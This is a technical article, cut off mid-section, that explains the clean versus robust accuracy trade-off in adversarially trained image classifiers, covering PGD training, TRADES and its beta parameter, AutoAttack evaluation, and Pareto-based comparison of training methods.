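# Clean accuracy versus robust accuracy: trade-off curves and the ranking of robust training methods

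## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Adversarial robustness is the extent to which the classifier keeps giving the right label when someone alters the picture to fool it. Ordinary classifiers have almost none. A network that labels 95% of a set of photographs correctly can get every one of them wrong after changes too small for a person to notice. Some training methods reduce this weakness, but the resulting networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. Comparing two such methods therefore means comparing accuracy on both altered and unaltered pictures, and the model that does better on one kind of picture often does worse on the other.

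A picture altered in this way is an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a cheap recipe for making one. For each pixel value they worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's loss (the error score that training pushes down), and then moved every value by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction:

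$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights, and the gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how the loss changes with each pixel value. The altered photograph looked the same as before, but GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, gave it a different label. Another network misclassified 89.4% of the pictures altered with this "fast gradient sign method" (FGSM), with an average confidence of 97.6%.

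### The two accuracies

The perturbation radius, $\epsilon$, limits how much an attacker may change an image. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the image with a different one. Most of the literature uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a radius of 8/255. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, each from 0 to 255. The attacker may change all of them, but none by more than 8, about 3% of the range. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, adopted this radius for their public leaderboard of robust models, along with 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. They also assume that the attacker knows the network completely, including its weights. Such radii are chosen so that the true label should stay the same for every allowed change.

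Write $f(x)$ for the label the network gives to picture $x$, and take $n$ test pictures $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i\big]$$

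$\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Because the second sum uses a minimum, a picture scores zero there if even one allowed perturbation $\delta$ produces a wrong label. The allowed perturbations include changing nothing ($\delta = 0$), so a picture that the network already gets wrong scores zero in both sums. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed clean accuracy, for any model at any radius.

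Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned this observation into an equation. (Theirs is the paper that introduced the training method TRADES.) In terms of errors rather than accuracies,

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of pictures the network gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but which lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes. Robust error is the sum of the two. This equation was written for two classes, but it also holds for ten, because every test picture is either already wrong, right but within $\epsilon$ of the boundary, or right and farther away.

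The RobustBench leaderboard has the figures to fill in the three bins for real models. Rounded to 100 test pictures, they come out like this for an ordinary network and for two well-known robust ones:

| Training | Wrong already | Right, but an attack flips it | Right under every attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| PGD adversarial training | 13 | 43 | 44 |
| TRADES | 15 | 32 | 53 |

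The TRADES model misclassifies two more clean images than the PGD-trained model, but an attack can flip eleven fewer of its correct predictions, so it classifies nine more images correctly under attack. Robust error counts both clean mistakes and boundary errors, which are correct predictions that an attack can flip. A method can therefore raise robust accuracy while making more clean mistakes, provided boundary errors fall by more than clean mistakes rise.

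### Training against the attack

FGSM takes a single step, and a single step often misses perturbations that a more patient search would find. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the more patient search:

1. Start at a random point within the allowed radius of the picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move every pixel value a small fixed step, of size $\alpha$, in the direction that increases the loss.
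4. If any value is now further than $\epsilon$ from the original, pull it back to the limit. (This is the projection.)
5. Repeat from step 2, typically between 7 and 100 times.

As one formula, with $\Pi$ for the pulling back and $k$ counting the repetitions,

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x + \delta^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

A run with 20 repetitions goes by the name PGD-20.

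Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this search inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training pictures small. They looked instead for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

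PGD adversarial training alternates between the attacker's problem, the inner maximum, and the trainer's problem, the outer minimum. For each batch, the trainer runs PGD on every picture against the current network, then updates the weights on the perturbed pictures with their correct labels. PGD starts afresh for the next batch because the network has changed. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2/255 inside the radius of 8/255.

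Danskin's theorem guarantees that the gradient at the inner maximum gives a descent direction for the outer problem, but only for smooth functions and exact maxima, and neural networks trained with PGD meet neither condition. Mądry and colleagues' case for the procedure is therefore mostly empirical. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values, which suggests that a single run finds a perturbation about as harmful as gradients can find. The worst-case loss also fell steadily during training. When they trained on FGSM examples at the same radius instead, the network fitted that narrow set of perturbations and had no robustness against PGD.

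The repeated search makes PGD adversarial training slow. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, timed it at 6,954 seconds for a small network, against 1,996 for the one-step version. It also lowers clean accuracy. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 87.3% with PGD adversarial training. That gap of about eight points is typical. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found a mean clean accuracy of 87.49% across 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, some 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design (7.9 points for the 41 models with an exact match). The min-max formula includes the unperturbed picture only as one of many allowed perturbations. TRADES adds a separate term for clean accuracy, with a weight to set the balance.

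### Measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate

The definition of robust accuracy asks for the worst perturbation, and nobody can compute that for a network of realistic size. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. What researchers report is the share of pictures that survived some particular attack. If the attack fails on a picture, a better one might still succeed, so the measured number can only be too high, never too low. (A verifier works from the other side: it proves that no allowed perturbation succeeds, and the resulting certified accuracy can only be too low.)

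How much a test overestimates robust accuracy depends on the attack it uses. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Some models lose far more accuracy than others under better attacks, so the choice of attack can affect how models rank.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced the failures of PGD to its fixed step size, which suits some networks and not others, and to its usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident in the right answer, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, even though the network may be easy to fool. One model tested in the paper had 81.30% clean accuracy and still had 79.67% under an improved PGD that used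 cross-entropy, but other attacks reduced its accuracy to about 40%.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed sequence of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. The first two are versions of PGD that shrink their step size when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that stays the same when all the network's output scores grow by a common factor, so overconfidence can't shrink its gradients. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images whose labels the earlier attacks failed to change.

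In a tutorial example from *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, a robust network labelled 46 of 50 test pictures correctly. Under a simple PGD attack, it still labelled 29 correctly. The first component of AutoAttack, run afresh on the original pictures, reduced the number to 27, and the second reduced it to 26. Measured robust accuracy for the same network was therefore 58% under PGD and 52% under the two AutoAttack components.

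Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 of them. The robust accuracy of TRADES fell from 56.43% to 53.08%, and that of a model Wang and Zhang published in 2019 fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. The Wang and Zhang model therefore went from 10 points above TRADES to 26 points below it.

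A weak attack can also hide the robust accuracy lost when clean accuracy rises. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, tested a variant of PGD adversarial training that stops the inner search early. Clean accuracy rose from 82.52% to 86.56%. Robust accuracy fell only from 53.58% to 53.22% under PGD-10, but it fell from 48.51% to 46.04% under AutoAttack, the stronger attack.

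AutoAttack gives only an upper estimate of robust accuracy, because attacks outside its set may succeed where it fails. The second-placed model on RobustBench, for example, is the first-placed model with an operation called MeanSparse added after training. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%, above the original's 73.71%, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowers it to 73.10%, below the original. RobustBench therefore ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found and lists the AutoAttack figure beside it.

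### What a results table shows

Nearly all papers on robust training present their results in a table with a row for each method, a column for clean accuracy and one or more columns for robust accuracy. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) compared three methods on CIFAR-10, using the same network design for each and testing them with a strong suite of attacks. The third, MART, is a later method that treats misclassified training pictures differently from correctly classified ones. Bold type marks the highest robust accuracy, as is customary.

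| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 84.85 | 50.80 |
| TRADES | 82.74 | 51.91 |
| MART | 80.51 | **51.93** |

MART has the highest robust accuracy in the table, 0.02 points above TRADES, but its clean accuracy is 2.2 points lower. When Gowal and colleagues repeated PGD adversarial training ten times, robust accuracy varied by about 0.23 points from run to run, so MART's lead over TRADES is well within the noise. MART differs more clearly from PGD adversarial training, with robust accuracy 1.1 points higher and clean accuracy 4.3 points lower.

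Often one method has the higher clean accuracy and another the higher robust accuracy. In the benchmark of Pan and Yao, a fast method called GAT scores 85.10% clean and 49.15% under AutoAttack, while PGD adversarial training with averaged weights scores 82.36% and 50.49%. The sixth-placed model on RobustBench has 95.19% clean accuracy, a point and a half more than the leader, but its robust accuracy is four points lower. Authors tend to say little about the measure on which their method does worse. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes the lower clean accuracy of its proposed defence as "a common trade-off in adversarial training" and robustness as the primary objective.

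When one method has higher robust accuracy and another has higher clean accuracy, sorting by robust accuracy ranks them but gives clean accuracy no weight beyond what robust accuracy already includes. Most of these methods also have a setting that, if changed, would produce a different pair of accuracies, so a row in the table shows only one of the results such a method can give.

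## The TRADES beta and other settings that trade one accuracy for the other

TRADES sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy with a single number, beta, which multiplies one of the two terms in the training loss. Both terms come from the equation that splits robust error into natural error (mistakes on clean inputs) and boundary error (correct predictions that an attack can flip).

### From robust error to a loss

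Start by putting a weight on boundary error:

$$\text{natural error} + \beta \cdot \text{boundary error}$$

With $\beta = 1$, this equals the robust error. With a larger $\beta$, a correct prediction that an attack can flip counts more than a mistake on a clean input.

Gradient-based training can't use this expression directly because both errors are counts. A tiny change to the network's weights usually changes no predictions, so the gradient of each count is zero almost everywhere. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced each count with a surrogate loss, a function that has useful gradients and is never smaller than the count. They worked this out for two classes, where the network gives a single score $f(x)$, positive for one class and negative for the other, and the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The prediction is right when $f(x)y$ is positive.

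The surrogate for natural error is $\phi(f(x)y)$, where $\phi$ could be the logistic loss, $\phi(\alpha) = \log_2(1 + e^{-\alpha})$. This loss is large when the score $f(x)$ has the wrong sign and close to zero when the score has the right sign and a large magnitude.

Boundary error takes a little more work. Write $x'$ for any picture within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{boundary error} &= \Pr\big[x \text{ is within } \epsilon \text{ of the boundary, and } f(x)y > 0\big] \\
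&\le \Pr\big[x \text{ is within } \epsilon \text{ of the boundary}\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}\,\max_{x'} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x')f(x) < 0\big] \\
&\le \mathbb{E}\,\max_{x'} \phi\big(f(x')f(x)/\lambda\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first inequality drops the condition that the prediction is right, and with it the label. The equality restates what it means to be near the boundary: some allowed perturbation changes the sign of the score. The last line swaps the count for the surrogate. Dividing by a positive $\lambda$ never changes a sign, so the bound holds for every such $\lambda$, and the theory leaves its value to the user. Adding the two surrogates gives the loss for two classes:

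$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(x)y\big) + \max_{x'} \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

The robustness term does not use labels, so it measures only whether the prediction stays the same when the image is perturbed. A misclassified image still adds to the loss if a perturbation would change the prediction. Unlabeled images can also contribute to this term.

With ten classes the network outputs a list of ten probabilities, $p(x)$. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, takes the place of the clean term, and a divergence between two lists of probabilities takes the place of the robustness term. The factor $1/\lambda$ moves out in front. Gowal and colleagues write the result with $\beta$ in its place:

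$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = -\log p_y(x) \; + \; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x+\delta) \,\|\, p(x)\big)$$

So $\beta = 1/\lambda$, and a small $\lambda$ in the original paper corresponds to a large $\beta$ in later ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_k q_k \log(q_k/p_k)$, is zero when $q$ and $p$ are equal and grows as they differ more.

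An example with two classes shows how beta affects training. Network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 on the clean picture and 0.4 under the worst perturbation, so the attack succeeds. Its cross-entropy is 0.22 and its divergence is 0.38. Network B gives the correct class 0.6 in both cases, so its cross-entropy is 0.51 and its divergence is zero. At $\beta = 0.5$, network A has the lower loss, 0.41 against 0.51. At $\beta = 6$, network B has the lower loss, 0.51 against 2.51. Training with a high beta therefore favours networks like B, whose predictions change less under attack but are less confident on clean pictures. Network B still classifies this picture correctly because 0.6 is a majority, but on a harder picture the lower confidence could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

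If training could minimise the error counts themselves, $\beta = 1$ would give the highest robust accuracy available, because the weighted sum is then exactly robust error. In practice, robust accuracy keeps rising well past $\beta = 1$, partly because the surrogate losses don't keep the scale of the counts. A beta of 6 therefore doesn't mean that one kind of error matters six times as much as the other. In a footnote, Zhang and colleagues say that $\lambda$ also has to account for the looseness of the bound on boundary error and for a function that their theorem applies to the clean term, which they left out for simplicity. They found the bound tight (within 0.007) when telling handwritten 1s from 3s, but that is an easy test, with robust accuracy above 99%.

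### The training algorithm

TRADES alternates between an attack and a weight update, as PGD adversarial training does. For each batch of pictures:

1. Compute the network's predictions on the clean pictures.
2. Copy each picture and add a very small amount of random noise to the copy.
3. Run PGD from the copy, with the divergence between the clean prediction and the copy's prediction as the loss to increase.
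4. Add the cross-entropy on the clean pictures to $\beta$ times the divergence, and update the weights to lower the total.

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used ten attack steps of 0.007 within a radius of 0.031, which is almost exactly 8/255 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. They started the attack from the original picture plus noise. Without the noise, the attack would never leave the original picture, because the divergence between a picture's prediction and itself is at its minimum of zero, where the gradient is also zero.

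Unlike the attack in PGD adversarial training, the TRADES attack doesn't use the correct label. It searches for the perturbation that changes the model's prediction most. The clean images enter both terms of the weight update. Beta doesn't directly affect the attack, because multiplying the divergence by a positive constant doesn't change which perturbation maximizes it, but it does affect every weight update.

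For this reason nobody can change the beta of a finished model. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) points out that users of these methods who want a different balance have to train again from scratch. Adversarial training is slow, so each extra value of beta takes a lot of computing time.

### What happens as beta grows

At $\beta = 0$, the loss is just the cross-entropy on clean images, as in ordinary training. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, only the divergence matters, and a network can reduce it to zero by giving every image the same prediction.

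Zhang and colleagues illustrate the two ends of the trade-off with a toy problem. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label flips every $\epsilon$ along the line. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has 100% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, because an attacker can flip every one of its answers. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% on both, because no attack can change its answer. The TRADES solution tends to the exact classifier as $\beta$ goes to zero and to the constant one as $\beta$ goes to infinity. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, a constant classifier would score only 10% on both accuracies, so robust accuracy must eventually come back down as $\beta$ increases.

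To see what happens in between, they trained ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 with ten values of beta, and measured robust accuracy with PGD-20. The last column below shows how many points of robust accuracy the model gained for each point of clean accuracy it lost, compared with the row above.

| Beta | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | – |
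| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 0.3 |

As beta rises, each point of clean accuracy lost yields steadily less robust accuracy, from more than six points between beta 0.1 and 0.2 to a third of a point between 4 and 5. The table leaves out the values 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 because clean accuracy barely changes from one to the next, so the rates would be mostly noise. For example, the rate from 0.8 to 1 would be 5.1, but clean accuracy differs by only 0.10 points there, less than the paper's reported spread of 0.2 to 0.3 for each figure. The last two rates in the table are unreliable for the same reason. Rates over wider ranges of beta are more reliable, and they fall from 4.2 (beta 0.1 to 1) to 1.6 (1 to 3) and 0.5 (3 to 5).

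Robust error is the sum of clean mistakes and boundary errors, which are correct predictions that an attack can flip. Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts boundary error by 12.9 points and adds 1.8 points of clean mistakes, so robust accuracy rises by 11.1 points. Raising it from 4 to 5 cuts boundary error by only 1.6 points and adds 1.2 points of clean mistakes, so robust accuracy rises by 0.4 points. The robustness term still reduces boundary error at high beta, but new clean mistakes offset a larger share of the reduction. Once clean mistakes rise faster than boundary errors fall, a higher beta lowers both accuracies.

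Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, ran a sweep on CIFAR-10 that went far enough to reach that point. They ran their own sweep because they wanted to use TRADES on ResNet-10, which is smaller than the networks used in the original tuning.

| Beta | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.64 | 16.52 |
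| 1 | 83.69 | 35.27 |
| 3 | 80.20 | 42.53 |
| 5 | 78.39 | 44.40 |
| 7 | 76.74 | 45.04 |
| 9 | 75.61 | 45.38 |
| 11 | 74.46 | 44.86 |
| 13 | 73.46 | 45.09 |
| 15 | 72.80 | 44.80 |

Robust accuracy is highest at beta 9. From there to beta 15, boundary error falls by 2.2 points but clean error rises by 2.8, so robust accuracy drops by 0.6 points. The model at beta 9 dominates all three models with a higher beta. The differences in robust accuracy past beta 9 are small and uneven, and the paper gives no spread, so robust accuracy may be levelling off rather than falling. Either way, the 2.8 points of clean accuracy lost between beta 9 and beta 15 bring no gain in robust accuracy.

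Ma and colleagues chose a beta of 9 for the rest of their experiments solely because it had the highest accuracy under PGD-20. A beta of 5 would have kept 2.8 more points of clean accuracy and lost one point of robust accuracy. It also had slightly higher accuracy under the single-step FGSM attack (50.22% against 50.06%). The best beta depends on the network, the attack used for tuning, and how one weighs the two accuracies.

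The choice of attack also affects the exchange rate and can change its sign. Zhang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10, a wider and deeper network, at beta 1 and beta 6. Clean accuracy fell from 88.64% to 84.92%. Under PGD-20, robust accuracy rose from 49.14% to 56.61%, a gain of 2.0 points for each point of clean accuracy lost. Under DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, it rose only from 59.10% to 61.38%, a rate of 0.6. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, as they ran it, robust accuracy fell from 84.03% to 81.24%. That attack flipped so few predictions that robust accuracy under it mostly followed clean accuracy.

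The size of the trade-off also depends on the dataset, and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, there is hardly any. In the same paper, raising beta from 0.1 to 5 on MNIST lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%, while robust accuracy rose from 91.09% to 95.65%. The paper's explanation is that MNIST is an easier task.

Zhang and colleagues describe TRADES as not very sensitive to $\lambda$, since any beta from 1 to 10 gave them classifiers with good clean and robust accuracy. That is reasonable advice for someone who wants a usable model, but the sensitivity is large for someone comparing methods. Raising beta from 1 to 5 on ResNet-18 changes clean accuracy by 5.3 points, more than the 4.3 points between the highest and lowest of the three methods that Gowal and colleagues compared.

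### Weighting clean and adversarial loss

A simpler way to set the balance is to mix the losses of ordinary and adversarial training. With $w$ for the weight, the loss is

$$(1-w)\, L(\theta, x, y) \; + \; w \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Setting $w = 0$ gives ordinary training, and $w = 1$ gives PGD adversarial training. Setting $w = 1/2$ weights the clean and perturbed pictures equally, which is called the half-half loss.

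The adversarial term here compares the prediction on the perturbed input with the correct label, whereas the robustness term in TRADES compares it with the prediction on the clean input. A very large beta therefore pushes TRADES towards the same prediction for every input. The weight $w$ stops at 1, where the loss still favours correct labels, so its most robust setting is ordinary PGD adversarial training.

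The weight's effect is uneven across its range. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-34 networks with $w$ between 0 and 1 and compared the running averages of internal features stored in the last normalisation layer. The averages for $w = 0$ were far from all the others, even those for $w = 0.1$, while the averages for non-zero weights largely overlapped. By this measure, raising $w$ from 0 to 0.1 changes the network more than raising it from 0.1 to 1. The TRADES sweep is similar, in that the network at beta 0.1 already has more than half the robust accuracy it has at beta 5.

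*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested the half-half loss on CIFAR-10 alongside PGD adversarial training and TRADES at beta 1, using two networks and AutoAttack.

| Training | ResNet-18: clean (%) | ResNet-18: robust (%) | WRN-32-10: clean (%) | WRN-32-10: robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 84.32 | 44.37 | 87.32 | 46.11 |
| Half-half loss | 87.34 | 40.06 | 89.27 | 44.81 |
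| TRADES, beta 1 | 87.88 | 40.32 | 87.20 | 49.81 |

Moving half the weight to clean pictures raised clean accuracy on both networks and lowered robust accuracy on both, as one would expect. The price differed. On ResNet-18 each point of clean accuracy cost 1.4 points of robust accuracy, and on the wider network it cost 0.7. (Whether a weighted loss can reach every worthwhile balance between the two accuracies is a separate question, which matters for tracing whole curves.)

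### The training radius

The strength of the training attack also moves a model along the curve. *Sparse Mixture Once-for-all Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-Off* (2023) names attack strength and the loss weight as the two things that fix a model's balance. Trainers usually change the strength through the perturbation radius, which can differ between training and testing. For example, a trainer can let the attack change each pixel value by up to 10 during training and then test the finished model at 8.

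*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens at both extremes of the attack radius. At radius zero the attacker can't change the picture, so PGD adversarial training becomes ordinary training. At a very large radius the attacker can turn any picture into any other, so the network can do no better than always predict the most frequent label. Increasing the radius can therefore take PGD adversarial training further than the loss weight can, to the same kind of constant classifier that a huge beta produces.

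Gowal and colleagues measured the effect of modestly increasing the training radius by training models at 8/255, 8.8/255 and 9.6/255 and testing them all at 8/255 with a strong suite of attacks. They did this with CIFAR-10 alone and with 500,000 extra images from the web, labelled by an ordinary classifier.

| Method and training radius | CIFAR-10 only: clean (%) | CIFAR-10 only: robust (%) | Extra images: clean (%) | Extra images: robust (%) |
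|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 8/255 | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| PGD training, 8.8/255 | 82.13 | 51.65 | 90.16 | 58.72 |
| PGD training, 9.6/255 | 83.60 | 51.81 | 89.39 | 58.77 |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 82.74 | 51.91 | 88.36 | 59.45 |
| TRADES, 8.8/255 | 82.93 | 52.80 | 86.86 | 59.21 |
| TRADES, 9.6/255 | 81.85 | 52.50 | 85.79 | 58.64 |

For PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alone, increasing the radius by 20% raised robust accuracy by one point and lowered clean accuracy by 1.25 points. The gain is well above the run-to-run spread of 0.23 points. The loss is about as large as the spread in clean accuracy, 1.2 points, which probably also explains why clean accuracy is lower at 8.8/255 than at 9.6/255. With the extra images, the runs are less noisy, and clean accuracy drops by 0.77 points with each increase in the radius. Robust accuracy rises by only 0.36 points in total, or about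 0.2 points for each point of clean accuracy lost.

The one-point gain on CIFAR-10 is enough to roughly match TRADES at the standard radius (51.81% against 51.91% robust accuracy), with slightly higher clean accuracy.

TRADES responds less predictably to a larger radius. On CIFAR-10 alone, a radius of 8.8/255 gave better results than 8/255 on both accuracies, though the change in clean accuracy was tiny. With the extra images, both accuracies fell at each of the two increases, so the standard radius was best on both. Gowal and colleagues suggest that TRADES gains little from a larger radius because its loss already controls the trade-off. Raising either beta or the radius favors robust accuracy over clean accuracy, so a model with a high beta may be close to the point where a larger radius lowers both. Tuning one with the other fixed therefore gives a best value that holds only for that setting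 of the other.

Papers present beta, the loss weight and the radius as ways to choose a balance between clean and robust accuracy. Other choices, such as the number of attack steps in training, can also shift that balance, even when no one describes them that way.

### Why equal beta does not mean equal position

Papers often compare new methods with TRADES, and many of these methods have their own weight on a robustness term. Setting both weights to the same value does not necessarily make the comparison fair, because the same value can put the two methods at very different points on their trade-off curves.

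One reason is that the weight multiplies different quantities in different losses. In the earlier example, network A's probability for the correct class drops from 0.8 to 0.4 under attack. Its divergence in TRADES is 0.38, while its adversarial cross-entropy in PGD training is 0.92, so with the same weight the PGD term is 2.4 times as large. Network B gives 0.6 in both cases, so its divergence is zero, while its adversarial cross-entropy is 0.51. TRADES can then reduce only the clean loss, whereas PGD training still pushes the perturbed prediction towards the label. The quantity can also differ between versions of TRADES, because Zhang and colleagues allow the clean and perturbed predictions to be swapped inside the robustness term, which would make network A's divergence 0.33.

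The same parameter can also have different effects in different papers and methods. In the 2019 paper, a larger $\lambda$ favours clean accuracy. In the paper by Wang, Chen and colleagues, $\lambda$ is the weight on the adversarial loss, from 0 to 1, so a larger $\lambda$ favours robust accuracy. Wang, Mo and colleagues write a general loss as the clean loss plus $\beta$ times the difference between adversarial and clean loss. At $\beta = 1$ the clean loss cancels, which leaves pure PGD adversarial training. They get TRADES by replacing the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which keeps the clean loss at full weight when $\beta = 1$.

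The effect of beta also depends on the network, even when the loss and the convention stay the same. In *Generalist++*, TRADES at beta 1 on ResNet-18 has 3.6 points more clean accuracy than PGD adversarial training and 4.1 points less robust accuracy. On the wider network, it has almost the same clean accuracy as PGD adversarial training and 3.7 points more robust accuracy. The two networks also had different learning rates and weight decay, which may account for some of this difference. The slope of the curve at a given beta varies too. Between beta 3 and 5, the exchange rate was about 1.0 in the ResNet-10 sweep and 0.5 in the ResNet-18 sweep.

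The training data and the kind of attack also affect how well TRADES performs. With the same type of network, the extra images that Gowal and colleagues added raised its clean accuracy by 5.6 points and its robust accuracy by 7.5 points. Ma and colleagues tuned beta for attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, then tried TRADES against attacks that limit the overall (Euclidean) size of the perturbation. They couldn't get reasonable robustness from it, so they left it out of those experiments. They write that one possible reason is that the best beta for the first kind of attack doesn't suit the second.

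Two models with the same weight on their robustness terms can have different accuracies, and the gap is especially wide between DBAT and TRADES. DBAT, the method in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (2023), gives the network twenty output classes for CIFAR-10 instead of ten, one set for clean images and one for adversarial images, and merges the two sets when it makes a prediction. A weight $\lambda$ sets how much the adversarial classes count in training. At $\lambda = 6$, DBAT has 92.76% clean accuracy and 44.80% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The well-known TRADES model with a beta of 6 has 84.92% and 53.08%, about eight points lower on clean accuracy and eight points higher on robust accuracy.

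No other weight in that paper closed the gap. As $\lambda$ went from 0.1 to 8, DBAT's clean accuracy stayed between 92.56% and 96.81%, and its robust accuracy never exceeded 45.91%. Training started to diverge when $\lambda$ was above 10. TRADES lost nearly all its robust accuracy when its weight was lowered to match DBAT's clean accuracy, and it didn't learn robust models at all with a weight below 0.1.

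## What makes one method better, and the case against single-point ranking

One training method can produce many models, depending on how someone sets beta, the loss weight or the training radius. This makes "better" harder to define for methods than for two trained models. A results table gives each method only one pair of accuracies, but readers tend to take the better pair as a sign of the better method.

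### Comparing two models

Each trained model has an operating point $(c, r)$, its clean accuracy and its robust accuracy. Model A dominates model B if

$$c_A \ge c_B \quad \text{and} \quad r_A \ge r_B,$$

with at least one of the two inequalities strict. Someone who cares only about these two accuracies never has a reason to choose B. If A has the higher clean accuracy and B the higher robust accuracy, neither dominates, and the models are incomparable. Incomparable models needn't be close. The ordinary network at the bottom of RobustBench, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, is incomparable with the leader (93.68% and 73.71%), though few people would hesitate between them.

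The Pareto frontier of a set of models consists of those that no other model in the set dominates. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard lists 99 models, and only three are on its frontier:

| Rank | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| 6 | 95.19 | 69.71 |
| 8 | 95.23 | 68.06 |

Each of the other 96 models loses to at least one of these three. The robust accuracy used here for each model is the lowest anyone has found. With AutoAttack figures instead, the frontier would have five models, because two more had high robust accuracy under AutoAttack that other attacks later lowered. So a frontier depends on the attack as well as on the models in the set. This frontier also provides little information about training methods, since the three models have different architectures and two of them are ensembles.

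### From models to methods

A method's trade-off curve is the set of operating points $(c(t), r(t))$, its clean and robust accuracy, obtained by training one model at each value of a trade-off parameter $t$, such as beta. The network, training data, test radius and attack are held fixed. *Closing the Gap* (2023), a paper on defences against attackers who can only query a model, sets up its comparison the same way, with both accuracies as functions of a defence parameter.

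To compare two curves, it helps to ask what a method can offer someone who insists on a certain clean accuracy. For a method $M$, let

$$R_M(c) = \max\{\, r(t) : c(t) \ge c \,\}$$

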